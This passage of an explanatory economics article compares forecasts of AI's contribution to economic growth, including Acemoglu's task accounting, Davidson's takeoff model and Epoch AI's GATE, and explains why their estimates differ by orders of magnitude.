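# Why Quantitative Models of AI and Economic Growth Disagree

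## The models and the growth rates they predict

Growth models of artificial intelligence (AI) are equations that predict economic output over time from assumptions about what AI can do, what it costs and how widely firms use it. Banks, international organizations and research groups have published many of these models since 2023, and their predictions differ widely. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve fall between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points, and the other two are 18 and 30. World output has lately grown by about 3 percent a year, a rate at which it doubles every 23 years. At 30 percent a year, it would double in less than three years. The research group Epoch AI calls growth above that rate "explosive."

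### Four models

The smallest figure in the collection comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who won the Nobel Prize in 2024. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) used the evidence then available to estimate how much AI could raise American productivity and output within about ten years. He calculates the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which means output per unit of labor and capital combined, by multiplying the share of the economy's work on which firms can profitably use AI by the average cost saving on that work. He then considers the effects on gross domestic product (GDP), wages and inequality. He leaves out the possibility that AI will change how science itself works, because he does not expect large advances of that kind within ten years. The published paper puts the TFP gain at no more than 0.66 percent over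 the decade. An earlier draft put it at 0.71 percent, and Cunningham's collection still uses that figure.

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimates how long the world would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. His simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, starts from a guess at the computing power needed to train AI for all cognitive work. Its other inputs are how fast spending on chips and research grows, how much that research yields, and how much the tasks AI cannot yet do hold back everything else. It then calculates software, hardware, spending and output year by year, which gives growth rates as a by-product. With Davidson's best guesses, the transition takes about five years. Across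 10,000 runs with randomly drawn inputs, the median transition takes about three years, and the median date for full automation is 2043. World output matters in the model mainly because a richer world buys more chips.

Epoch AI, which had programmed Davidson's model for him, released its own model, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), in March 2025. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) presents it as a way to combine the engineering of AI with the theory of growth. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), calls it an "integrated assessment model", a term from climate economics for models that link the climate to the economy. Users enter values for inputs such as the computing power that full automation requires, the returns to research on chips and algorithms, and the cost of building chip factories quickly. The model then calculates paths for investment, the share of tasks that AI can do, and gross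 world product (GWP), the GDP of the whole world. Davidson sets the growth rate of investment by hand, whereas in GATE an imaginary planner decides each year how much of the world's output to consume and how much to invest in AI, to make a typical household as well off as possible over time.

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), Philip Trammell of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia examine the conditions under which AI would end the roughly constant growth of the industrial era. Their inputs are assumptions about whether machines can replace people in making goods, in research or in both, and whether some natural resource stays fixed. These assumptions determine the type of growth. In some scenarios, the growth rate rises and then holds steady. In others, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, which they call double-exponential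 growth. In the most extreme, hyperbolic growth, output would reach infinity at a finite date if the equations held forever. Trammell and Korinek give conditions for each type but no calibrated forecast, and they expressly decline to say how probable any scenario is.

### Production functions, productivity and tasks

All four start from a production function, a formula for how much an economy can make from given inputs. The textbook version is

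Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where Y is output (GDP, for a country), K is the stock of machines, buildings and other capital, L is labor, and α is the share of income that goes to capital, about one third. A is TFP. If an economy doubles both its workers and its machines, Y doubles and A stays put. If it gets more out of the same workers and machines, A has risen.

A gain in TFP leads to a larger gain in GDP, because a richer economy also invests more. If TFP rises by 1 percent, output rises by 1 percent at once. People save their usual fraction of the extra income, and capital builds up until it returns to its old proportion to output. By then output has risen by 1/(1−α) percent, or 1.5 percent. Acemoglu's 0.66 percent gain in TFP would therefore become a gain of about 1 percent in GDP, and his own calculation gives 0.93 to 1.16 percent. The same factor appears in work by the Organisation for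 Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), summarized by Cunningham, which estimates that the United States would gain 0.25 to 0.6 points a year in TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points in growth of output per worker. Acemoglu points out that households pay for the new machines by consuming less, so the increase in GDP beyond the increase in TFP adds nothing to welfare.

Economists also distinguish a level effect, which raises output once, from a growth effect, which raises the growth rate permanently. A 2023 essay by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek includes both. It assumes that AI makes knowledge workers 30 percent more productive and that their work makes up 60 percent of the economy, which raises output by 18 percent. Spread over ten years, this adds 1.7 points a year to growth, which then returns to its old rate. The essay then adds a growth effect of one point a year,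 since more productive knowledge workers should also innovate faster. If productivity would otherwise grow 1.5 percent a year, the level effect alone leaves it 59 percent higher after twenty years than at the start. Adding the growth effect makes it 93 percent higher, and the gap keeps widening. Over the first ten years, however, the two effects are hard to tell apart in the data, because the level effect also raises growth while it is being phased in.

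How far AI can push output depends on what happens when one input becomes plentiful and another stays scarce. The measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ. When one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the other, firms use σ percent more of it relative to the other. Take an economy with two inputs of equal weight, machines and people:

Y = [½ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

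Suppose one machine and one person produce an output of 1, and the number of machines then rises to 100 while the number of people stays the same. With σ at 0.5, output rises to 1.98, and adding more machines can never raise it above 2. With σ at 1, where the formula becomes the textbook one with α at one half, output rises to 10. With σ at 2, it reaches 30. If machines and people are perfect substitutes, it reaches 50.5 and then grows almost in proportion to the number of machines. The scarce input therefore limits output when σ is below 1, while growth in the plentiful input can sustain output growth by itself when σ is above 1. Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity between capital and labor at 1 or lower, and much of their paper examines what would happen if AI raised it.

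The last idea the models share is that an economy is a set of tasks. A bank loan, for example, takes data entry, a credit check, a talk with the applicant and a decision. People do some tasks and machines do others, and automation moves tasks from people to machines. AI's reach can therefore be measured by the task share, which is the fraction of the economy's work, weighted by its value, that AI performs or improves. Dividing the economy into tasks also explains why partial automation helps. If machines take over half of all tasks and people move to the other half, each remaining task has twice as many people, and output can double if the machines keep pace. Whether output can much more than double depends on σ between tasks. Davidson's best guess is 0.67 and GATE's default is 0.61, so in both models the tasks left to people hold back output.

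### The forecasts on one scale

Authors report their results as ten-year totals, doubling times or annual rates, so comparing them requires converting them all to annual rates. The tenth root of a ten-year growth factor gives the annual factor: 1.0066 to the power of one tenth is 1.00066, so Acemoglu's 0.66 percent over ten years is about 0.07 points a year. (He prints 0.064, a negligible difference.) Davidson gives doubling times for world output at various points before full automation. A doubling time of d years means annual growth of 2^(1/d) − 1. His median doubling times are 21.1 years at ten years before full automation, 8.4 at five, 2.4 at two and 0.7 at one, or annual growth of 3.3, 8.6, 33 and about 170 percent. GATE needs no conversion, as Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that GWP grows by 23 percent in 2027 in its default run.

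The table compares these with a selection from Cunningham's collection. The additional rows come from the investment bank Goldman Sachs, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania, a paper for the European Central Bank (ECB), and a set of scenarios by Korinek and Donghyun Suh. A plus sign marks growth that AI adds to the ordinary rate. Figures without one are the total growth rate. The last column shows whether the authors fix what AI can do, assume a path for it, or compute it inside the model.

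| Forecast | Quantity measured | Region | Period | Annual equivalent | AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP, up 0.66% in all | United States | Ten years | +0.07 points | Fixed |
| Acemoglu | GDP, up 0.93–1.16% in all | United States | Ten years | +0.09 to 0.12 points | Fixed |
| Penn Wharton | Productivity and GDP, up 1.5% in all | United States | To 2035 | +0.15 points | Fixed |
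| IMF | Productivity, up about 1% in all | Europe | Five years | +0.2 points | Fixed |
| Paper for the ECB | TFP, up 2.9% in all | Euro area | Ten years | +0.3 points | Fixed |
| OECD | TFP | United States | Ten years | +0.25 to 0.6 points | Fixed |
| Goldman Sachs | GDP, up 7% in all | World | Ten years | +0.7 points | Fixed |
| Goldman Sachs | Output per worker | United States | Ten years from wide adoption | +1.5 points | Fixed |
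| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | Productivity, up 18% in all, plus a lasting point | United States | Ten years | +2.7 points | Fixed |
| Korinek and Suh | GDP | Advanced economies | Full automation within 20 years | 18% | Assumed path to all tasks |
| Davidson | GWP | World | 10, 5, 2 and 1 years before full automation | 3.3%, 8.6%, 33%, 170% | Computed |
| GATE, default run | GWP | World | 2027 | 23% | Computed |
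| GATE, with three optional brakes | GWP | World | When AI can do 40% of tasks | 12% | Computed |
| Trammell and Korinek | Type of growth | None in particular | Long run | None given | Assumed |

The last column best separates the low forecasts from the high ones. Every forecast that holds AI's abilities near their 2023 or 2024 levels is below 3 points. The high rates appear only in models where AI eventually does most or all work, whether that is an assumption or a result.

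The low estimates are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they share methods and assumptions. The ECB and IMF papers both apply Acemoglu's method to Europe. The IMF paper and Penn Wharton use his estimate that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of the exposed work. Cunningham's collection also includes a Bank for International Settlements entry in which AI adds 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The bank's economists assumed that figure, drawing partly on Goldman Sachs, and calculated its effect on GDP.

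### How much of the gap is in the units

Careless conversion can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) sets Acemoglu's 0.71 percent beside Korinek and Suh's 18 percent and describes the difference as 25-fold. That calculation divides Korinek and Suh's yearly rate by Acemoglu's ten-year total. When both are expressed as annual rates, the ratio is about 250. The article also applies every forecast to US GDP, as disclosed in a note under its chart, although GATE's growth rates are for the world.

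More often the mismatch makes the gap look larger than it is. The usual comparison, 0.07 against 23, gives a ratio of roughly 350, but the 23 percent includes growth that would have happened anyway. Subtracting the recent average of 3 percent leaves 20 points.

Acemoglu's headline number is also for TFP, while GATE's is for output. In GDP terms, Acemoglu's figure rises to about 0.1 points, or 0.15 on his most generous assumption about investment. Epoch AI holds TFP constant in GATE, so all of the model's growth comes from more inputs, mainly AI workers, which are running copies of AI systems that do work people used to do. By the model's own accounting, the run with 23 percent growth has no TFP growth, which is less than Acemoglu predicts. A national statistician who counted only human workers would record some of the 23 percent as TFP growth. The two models can therefore only be compared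 meaningfully on output.

Geography matters less and has the opposite effect. One Goldman Sachs report gives both the 0.7-point figure for the world and the 1.5-point figure for the United States, though the first measures GDP and the second output per worker. The OECD projects gains for several other G7 economies that are up to 50 percent smaller than those for the United States, because less of their work suits AI and the OECD's economists assume that their firms adopt it more slowly. A worldwide version of Acemoglu's estimate would therefore probably be lower than the American one, which would slightly widen the gap with GATE.

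The year a growth rate refers to matters much more. In Davidson's simulation, growth without AI would be about 3 percent a year, and ten years before full automation AI adds only about 0.3 points to that, the same as the ECB paper expects for the euro area. Nine years later, output more than doubles within a year. Davidson warns that even these rates are too high, because he leaves out the delay between having an AI system and putting it to use. Korinek and Suh's scenario is also cited with two different growth rates. Acemoglu cites it as a doubling of GDP in ten years, which is 7 percent a year, and Cunningham cites it as 18 percent a year. The likely explanation is that growth speeds up over time, and that Acemoglu's figure is the average for the first decade while Cunningham's is the rate at full automation.

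GATE's 23 percent also comes from a hypothetical run. The model assumes a planner who knows from the start that every task will eventually be automated, and who therefore invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Epoch AI's own documentation puts the major AI firms' actual spending in 2024 at around $200 billion. Potlogea and Ho consider the growth figure for 2027 extremely unlikely to be right. They also ran the model with three optional assumptions that slow growth: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers cannot change tasks. Growth was then 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, which is far below the default run but still four times the recent average.

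The models differ most in what AI can do. Acemoglu estimates that firms will profitably use AI for 4.6 percent of tasks after ten years. In GATE's default run, growth passes 20 percent a year when AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and reaches the explosive range at 50 to 70 percent. The models also define "task" differently. Davidson counts only cognitive tasks, while GATE counts all work and lets software without a body do it. Davidson and GATE both track what AI could do, while Acemoglu tries to estimate what firms will find worth using it for.

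By a rough calculation, matching the units and the task share removes a factor of ten from the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and GATE's, and leaves a factor of nearly thirty. Acemoglu's average cost saving is 14.4 percent. If that stays fixed and his task share rises from 4.6 to 30 percent, the TFP gain over ten years becomes 4.3 percent. Multiplying by 1.5 to convert TFP to GDP gives about 0.6 points of added growth a year, some ten times his headline figure. In GATE, AI adds at least 17 points a year at the same task share. Even extended to every task in the economy, Acemoglu's formula yields only about 2 points a year, and he built it for much smaller changes. Part of the remaining gap comes from the planner's extraordinary spending. The rest comes from features of GATE that Acemoglu's formula lacks, chiefly a workforce of AI systems that grows as fast as people are willing to invest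 in it.

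## Adding up cost savings task by task

Acemoglu's estimate and most of those near it come from a method that the economists Haskel and Corrado call "task accounting." The forecaster divides the economy's work into tasks, estimates how much AI will reduce the cost of each, and adds up the savings, giving more weight to tasks that cost more. Haskel and Corrado quote projections of 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra annual growth in output per worker. Most of these projections use task accounting, so much of the spread must come from the numbers that forecasters put in.

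### Hulten's theorem

The procedure rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose that translating documents makes up 5 percent of an economy's costs, and AI makes translation 10 percent cheaper. The economy can then produce what it did before for 0.5 percent less, or about 0.5 percent more for the same outlay. For many tasks, the gain is a weighted sum:

percentage gain in TFP ≈ s₁ · c₁ + s₂ · c₂ + s₃ · c₃ + …

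where s is a task's share of total costs and c is the percentage by which its cost falls. If AI affects only some tasks, the sum equals their combined share times their average cost saving.

The formula leaves out how firms respond to lower costs, but this matters little for a small change in an efficient economy. Cheaper translation should lead firms to translate more and rearrange other work around it, yet that response adds almost nothing to the direct saving. Firms in such an economy have already spent on each task up to the point where another dollar yields as much as it would anywhere else, so moving a few dollars between tasks makes hardly any difference. The direct saving is therefore practically the whole effect, and a forecaster can calculate it without knowing σ.

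Real economies are not fully efficient. When a monopoly or a tax keeps an activity too small, its share of costs understates its value, because a dollar moved into it yields more than it did in its previous use. For AI, the size of the change matters more than these inefficiencies. If a task that makes up 20 percent of costs becomes 1 percent cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.2 percent whether σ is 0.5 or 2. If the task becomes ten times cheaper, TFP rises by 34 percent with σ at 0.5, by 58 percent with σ at 1, and by 180 percent with σ at 2. The results differ because a large change alters the cost shares. The task grows to 71 percent of costs with σ at 2, but shrinks to 7 percent with σ at 0.5, where improving it further achieves little. Multiplying the original 20 percent share by the 90 percent saving gives 18 percent, which is too low in all three cases.

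### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu builds his estimate from four numbers. The first is the share of work that AI could affect. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) rated, with help from the language model GPT-4, how much of the activity in each task AI could perform. Acemoglu groups these ratings by occupation, weights each occupation by its share of American wages, and concludes that 20 percent of the country's labor tasks are "exposed" to AI.

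The second number is the fraction of exposed tasks that firms will find it profitable to hand to AI within ten years. Acemoglu bases this on Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who studied computer vision, which is software that interprets images, and estimated that AI could profitably do 23 percent of the exposed vision tasks. He applies the 23 percent to exposed tasks of every kind, so his task share is 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6 percent.

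The third number is the saving in labor costs, which he takes from two experiments of 2023. Noy and Zhang found that people doing professional writing with ChatGPT finished about 40 percent faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer service workers with an AI assistant resolved 14 percent more problems per hour. The average is 27 percent. Labor is only part of what a task costs, however, so Acemoglu multiplies by labor's share of costs in each industry, which averages about 53 percent. The saving in total cost is then 14.4 percent. The whole calculation is

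0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66 percent of TFP over ten years.

Hulten's theorem is meant for changes this small. With a task share of 4.6 percent and a cost saving of 14.4 percent, the exact gain lies between 0.67 and 0.77 percent for any σ from 0 to 2. A much larger estimate would require different inputs or additional effects that the formula leaves out.

The 23 percent looks like the weakest input. A firm usually has to fit a vision system to its own premises and products, while an employee can start using a chatbot the same day, so the profitable fraction of language tasks could well be higher. The savings figure also depends on which experiments go into the average. Peng and colleagues (2023) found that programmers with an AI assistant worked 56 percent faster. Including this finding, or allowing for cheaper AI chips, raises Acemoglu's result to about 0.9 percent. He leaves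 the finding out of his main estimate because he doubts that gains of this size apply widely.

Acemoglu also thinks that 0.66 percent may be too high. Both experiments measured what he calls easy-to-learn tasks, where success is simple to define and check, such as writing a program that passes its tests. In hard-to-learn tasks, the right decision depends heavily on context, and no objective measure shows whether it was right. For example, nobody may ever know whether a doctor chose the best treatment for a lingering cough. AI has to learn such tasks largely by imitating people, and Acemoglu expects it to save less there. He classes at most 73 percent of exposed tasks as easy and assumes that the gain in hard ones is a quarter as large. The average gain falls to 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25, or 80 percent of the original, and TFP rises by at most 0.53 percent. He calls these assumptions speculative,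 and the one-quarter figure is not based on any measurement.

His GDP range of 0.93 to 1.16 percent assumes that the capital stock grows in proportion to TFP. If firms invest as heavily as they did during earlier waves of automation, the upper bound rises to between 1.4 and 1.56 percent. After allowing for hard-to-learn tasks, he puts the GDP gain at no more than 0.90 percent.

### Larger inputs, larger estimates

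The Penn Wharton estimate uses nearly the same formula as Acemoglu's but is more than twice as large. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) keeps the 23 percent and assumes a slightly smaller initial labor saving of 25 percent. But he finds that 40 percent of labor income is exposed, twice Acemoglu's figure, although both use the same ratings.

The difference comes from how the two economists read those ratings. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five classes, according to whether AI could do none of the task, up to half, 50 to 90 percent, 90 to 99 percent, or all of it. For convenience, they scored the classes 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. By Arnon's account, Acemoglu read these scores as the share of a task that AI could do. He wanted to count tasks of which AI could do more than half, so he dropped the class scored 0.5, and his 20 percent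 covers only tasks of which AI could do at least 90 percent. Arnon restores the missing class and weights each class by the midpoint of its range.

With 40 percent exposure, a 25 percent labor saving and Acemoglu's labor share, the formula gives 1.2 percent. Arnon also assumes that AI improves and that the more exposed industries grow faster than the rest. The affected share of GDP rises from just under 10 to about 15 percent over two decades, and the labor saving rises to 40 percent in the longer run. Because he assumes slow adoption, only part of the gain arrives by 2035, when TFP is 1.5 percent higher, and the gain reaches nearly 3 percent by 2055.

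The numbers in Goldman Sachs's March 2023 report can go into Hulten's formula, although the report did not use his theorem. According to Cunningham's summary, the bank's economists identified 13 of 39 standard work activities that generative AI could perform at moderate difficulty, and concluded that AI could replace up to a quarter of current work. They expected output per worker to rise by 15 percent over ten years. Dividing 15 percent by a quarter implies an average labor saving of about 60 percent. Acemoglu's equivalent gain is 4.6 percent of tasks times a 27 percent saving, or 1.2 percent, about a twelfth of Goldman's. Goldman's task share is more than five times his, and its labor saving is a little over twice his. Acemoglu counted only the tasks that firms could automate at a profit, which Goldman did not do. Without that restriction, his task share would be 20 percent, close to Goldman's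 quarter.

Part of this disagreement may arise because the forecasts cover different ten-year periods. Acemoglu's began in 2024, while Goldman's begins once adoption is widespread. Goldman's economists note that past productivity booms started about twenty years after the underlying invention, when around half of businesses were using it.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, made two kinds of estimate. The first assumed that AI would raise productivity as much as earlier technologies did. Matching European electrification in the 1920s would add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and matching the American digital boom around 2000 would add 0.8. The second applied Acemoglu's formula with values from their own reading of the research, which gave a median of 0.68 points a year of TFP growth, ten times his figure. Greater exposure alone cannot explain the difference.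 If every task in the economy were exposed, with 23 percent of them profitable to automate and a saving of 14.4 percent, TFP would rise by 3.3 percent in ten years, less than half of what Aghion and Bunel expect. They must therefore assume that more of the exposed tasks are profitable to automate, that savings are larger, or both. Newer evidence on savings explains only a little of the gap. They cite a finding that workers with an AI assistant were 14 percent more productive in the first month and about 25 percent more productive after three months. Using the later figure for customer service would raise Acemoglu's average labor saving from 27 to about 33 percent.

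The OECD's economists assume that AI cuts the cost of the tasks it helps with by 30 percent, roughly double Acemoglu's saving in total cost. Their result of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year then implies that AI affects about 8 to 20 percent of the economy. They also work industry by industry, which captures two effects that a single multiplication misses. Cheaper business services reduce costs for every industry that buys them, which raises the total. But industries that AI barely helps tend to take up a growing share of spending, which lowers the total. The economics blogger himaginary (2025), in *奇跡か伝説か?* (a translation of the OECD paper's title, "Miracle or Myth?"), reproduces a later abstract that raises the range to between 0.3 and 0.9 points.

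Official budget forecasts in the United States have stayed near the low end. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* reports that in February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office expected AI investment and use to add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade.

### Time savings estimated from usage

All of these savings come from experiments or from assumptions based on them. *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, November 2025) instead estimates how much time people save in ordinary use. Tamkin and McCrory work at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. They sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each piece of work would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. They matched the conversations to tasks in a US government database of occupations, weighted the tasks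 by time and wages, and assumed no gain for tasks that did not appear in the sample. By Claude's estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80 percent. Tamkin and McCrory calculate that if the whole economy adopted these models within ten years and the models never improved, output per worker would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster and TFP about 1.1 points faster.

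Adhikari's *The AI Productivity Gap* (2026) compares this calculation with Acemoglu's, input by input. It reports that the affected tasks make up 18 to 20 percent of wages in both studies, and that almost the whole gap between their results comes from the time saving. But Anthropic's published results suggest a smaller share of wages. Tamkin and McCrory put the natural logarithm of the speedup into Hulten's formula. An 80 percent time saving means people work five times as fast, and the logarithm of 5 is 1.61. A total gain of about 18 percent over ten years therefore implies that AI affects roughly 18/1.61, or 11 percent, of the wage bill.

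On these figures, the gain in output per worker is more than fourteen times Acemoglu's. The wider task share accounts for a factor of 2.4, since Tamkin and McCrory apply no profitability test. They reason that people who use Claude for a task have already decided it is worth the cost. The larger time saving accounts for a factor of 3. The logarithm adds another factor of 2, because Acemoglu's version of the formula would count an 80 percent saving as 0.80. The choice of formula makes little difference for small savings (27 percent becomes 0.31), but for large ones it requires an assumption about σ. The logarithm is correct if σ is 1 and overstates the gain if σ is lower.

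There are several reasons to think the 80 percent is too high. People bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, whereas an experimenter assigns tasks at random, including ones AI does poorly, so treating the saving as typical of every instance of a task overstates the total. The conversations also leave out later work, such as checking the answer, correcting it, or returning to the problem the next day. Anthropic notes that controlled trials have usually found smaller savings, of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and in some cases a loss of time. It is also not always clear that the AI did work somebody would otherwise have done. Anthropic's example is a conversation that its system matches to a teacher's task of giving a lecture, but that may not reduce the time spent lecturing.

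The estimates of Claude's usefulness also come from Claude itself. Tamkin and McCrory tested its time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is a respectable result, since Claude saw only a title and a short description of each task. However, Claude tended to overestimate how long people take without AI, which inflates the estimated saving. The test also covered only software tasks, and only the time people need without AI.

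In January 2026 Anthropic revised its estimate to allow for unreliable output. It multiplied each time saving by Claude's estimated success rate on that task, which lowered the gain from 1.8 points a year to 1.2 for conversations on its website and 1.0 for businesses that connect Claude to their own software. If the tasks within a job are also poor substitutes for one another (σ = 0.5), the gains fall to 0.8 and 0.6 points, which are still five to seven times Acemoglu's figure on the same measure. Anthropic counts only tasks that appear at least 200 times in its sample. According to Adhikari, including the rarer ones would raise the total to about 5 points a year.

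Some of the remaining difference is probably real, because the experiments behind Acemoglu's 27 percent took place in 2022 and 2023, and the models in Anthropic's data are much better. Adhikari expects the truth to lie between the two estimates. A large randomized trial of current models on the full range of tasks people use them for would reduce the uncertainty considerably.

The table puts the estimates into the same form. Shares and savings marked "implied" come from working backward from the published result.

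| Estimate | Share of work affected | Saving on that work | Gain a year | Main reason it exceeds Acemoglu's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 27% of labor cost | 0.07 points, TFP | |
| Arnon (Penn Wharton) | Just under 10%, rising to 15% | 25% of labor cost, rising to 40% | 0.15 points, TFP | Twice the exposure |
| OECD | 8–20%, implied | 30% of cost | 0.25–0.6 points, TFP | Wider use and larger savings |
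| Aghion and Bunel | 47%, implied, if savings match Acemoglu's | Own reading of the research | 0.68 points, TFP | More tasks profitable, larger savings, or both |
| Goldman Sachs | Up to 25% | 60% of labor cost, implied | 1.5 points, output per worker | No profitability test |
| Tamkin and McCrory | 11%, implied | 80% of labor time | 1.8 points, output per worker | Larger time savings, counted in logarithms |

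### Objections to the calculation

Many of Acemoglu's critics accept his arithmetic but object to what he left out. For example, *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts his paper as a reasonable estimate of what firms save when AI takes over work that people do now, but argues that AI has larger effects through other channels.

One of these is the deepening of automation, Acemoglu's term for improvements to tasks that machines already do. He sets it aside because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots, factory equipment and earlier software took over. He cites Eloundou and colleagues, who found that jobs highly exposed to AI tend to be less exposed to robots. In response, the essay argues that the same kind of neural network that runs chatbots also trains robots, steers cars and detects card fraud. It adds that much of the growth of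 the second industrial revolution came from using electricity, machine tools and cheaper steel to improve processes that were already mechanized.

Work by the economists Jones and Tonetti strengthens this objection and extends it to the tasks that Acemoglu does count. When machines improve gradually, a firm automates a task when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes afterward, because machines keep improving faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this gap in improvement rates is at least 3 percentage points a year across the American industries they study. If that held for AI, once firms had automated Acemoglu's 4.6 percent of tasks, further improvement on those tasks would add about 0.14 points a year to TFP growth. That is twice his whole estimate, and it would continue after his ten-year period ended. His formula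 omits this effect because it counts only one saving per task.

Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out new products and new kinds of work. He agrees that these could raise productivity more than doing existing tasks more cheaply, but he sees little sign that AI research is aimed at creating useful new work for people. He also warns that some new tasks will be harmful, such as producing deepfakes, manipulative advertising and cyberattacks. To illustrate, he uses a study of social media in which each user brings in about $53 a month in revenue while the harm to welfare is worth $19. At the same ratio, AI could appear to raise GDP by 2 percent while lowering welfare by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of consumption. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that there is no evidence that AI's harms will resemble those of social media, or that harmful new tasks will outweigh useful ones. The objection is fair,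 but it affects only the illustration, since Acemoglu's 0.66 percent includes neither harmful nor useful new tasks. Arnon also leaves out new products, along with changes in quality and any effect of AI on innovation.

According to the essay, the most important thing Acemoglu chose to leave out is AI's effect on science, because faster research could in turn produce better AI.

The remaining objection is that Acemoglu takes his savings from experiments with the chatbots of 2022 and 2023 and applies them to a whole decade. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* suggests that few estimates of AI exposure made in 2018 would have included graphic design or creative writing, both of which were near the top of such lists a few years later. Acemoglu has a partial answer. The exposure ratings already allow for some improvement, including new software built on language models, and he expects later gains to come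 from hard-to-learn tasks, where AI should save less. He also presents the calculation as a way to base forecasts on the available evidence, and in 2024 there was little evidence about better models.

Anthropic's January 2026 study cites tests by the research group METR in which Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, could complete about half of software tasks that take a person five hours. Models this capable can affect every input at once, because they expose more tasks to AI, make more of them profitable to automate and save more time on each. Arnon lets the inputs grow but assumes they do so slowly, and his estimated TFP gain is still only 3.7 percent by 2075. Hulten's formula cannot show whether that pace is right, because it takes the task share as given. Predicting the share requires a separate model of how quickly AI's abilities grow.

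## Predicting automation from computing power

The Full Takeoff Model and GATE calculate a new task share every year, whereas Acemoglu fixes his at 4.6 percent. In both models, spending on AI buys chips, which supply computation together with better algorithms. The computation that developers use to train a system determines which tasks it can do, and the computation left for running trained systems determines how many AI workers do those tasks.

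### From dollars to AI workers

Both models measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Epoch AI's benchmark chip, the H100, costs about $30,000 and performs about 10^15 FLOP a second. That is 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, or about 10^18 a year per dollar of hardware. Large data centers get less computation per dollar because they also need cooling, power and fast connections between chips.

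Better algorithms have the same effect as more chips. Epoch AI cites studies in which the computation needed to reach a given score on a test halved every 9 to 16 months. Both models therefore work with effective compute, which for a training run is

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms

If the algorithms of 2025 are ten times as efficient as those of 2020, a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 2025 counts as 10^26 in 2020 terms. Both models express differences in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because the numbers are so large. Davidson estimates that once investors recognize AI's potential, the effective compute in the largest training run will grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, before counting any help from AI itself. Growth then slows to about 0.4 because developers cannot keep raising the share of the world's chips they devote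 to a single run.

Developers train a model once, producing a file of numbers, the model's weights, that they can copy as often as they like. But running the model takes computation every time. In GATE, the number of AI workers on a task is the computation used to run AI on that task, divided by the computation needed to match one human worker. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 10^28 effective FLOP a year available for running AI at the start of 2025. This would support only 10,000 AI workers on a task that takes 10^24 FLOP per worker per year, but ten billion, nearly three times the human labor force, on a task that takes 10^18.

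Using more computation for training lets AI do more tasks but leaves less computation for running AI workers. In GATE, a planner chooses how to divide computation between the two each year. Davidson instead uses a rule. Once investors recognize AI's potential, the largest training run's share of the world's computation roughly triples every year until it reaches a ceiling.

Computation used to run a system can also substitute for computation used to train it, and vice versa, because a system often does better if it works on a problem for longer. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a math problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thinks such methods could reduce the training computation needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and including them in his model brings the date forward by about five years.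 Epoch AI assumes that using 100 times as much computation to run a system can replace a tenfold increase in training computation. It limits this substitution to tasks that would otherwise need a training run about 300 times larger, the hardest of which take 100,000 times as much computation to run.

### The training requirement and its biological origins

Davidson ranks the effective compute needed to train AI for every task as the most important input for the speed of automation. Both models take this number from a 2020 report known as "Bio Anchors" by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated, partly from biology, how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system with 2020 algorithms. One of her anchors is the computation a human brain performs in its first thirty years, which she put at about 10^24 FLOP. Another is the far larger amount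 performed over the whole of evolution.

Much of the range between these anchors depends on what Cotra called the horizon length, which is how long a system must work before its trainers can tell whether a change has improved it. A system learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, whereas one learning to run a company might not get it for months. Davidson estimates that lengthening the horizon from ten seconds to one month raises the computation needed for training by about five orders of magnitude.

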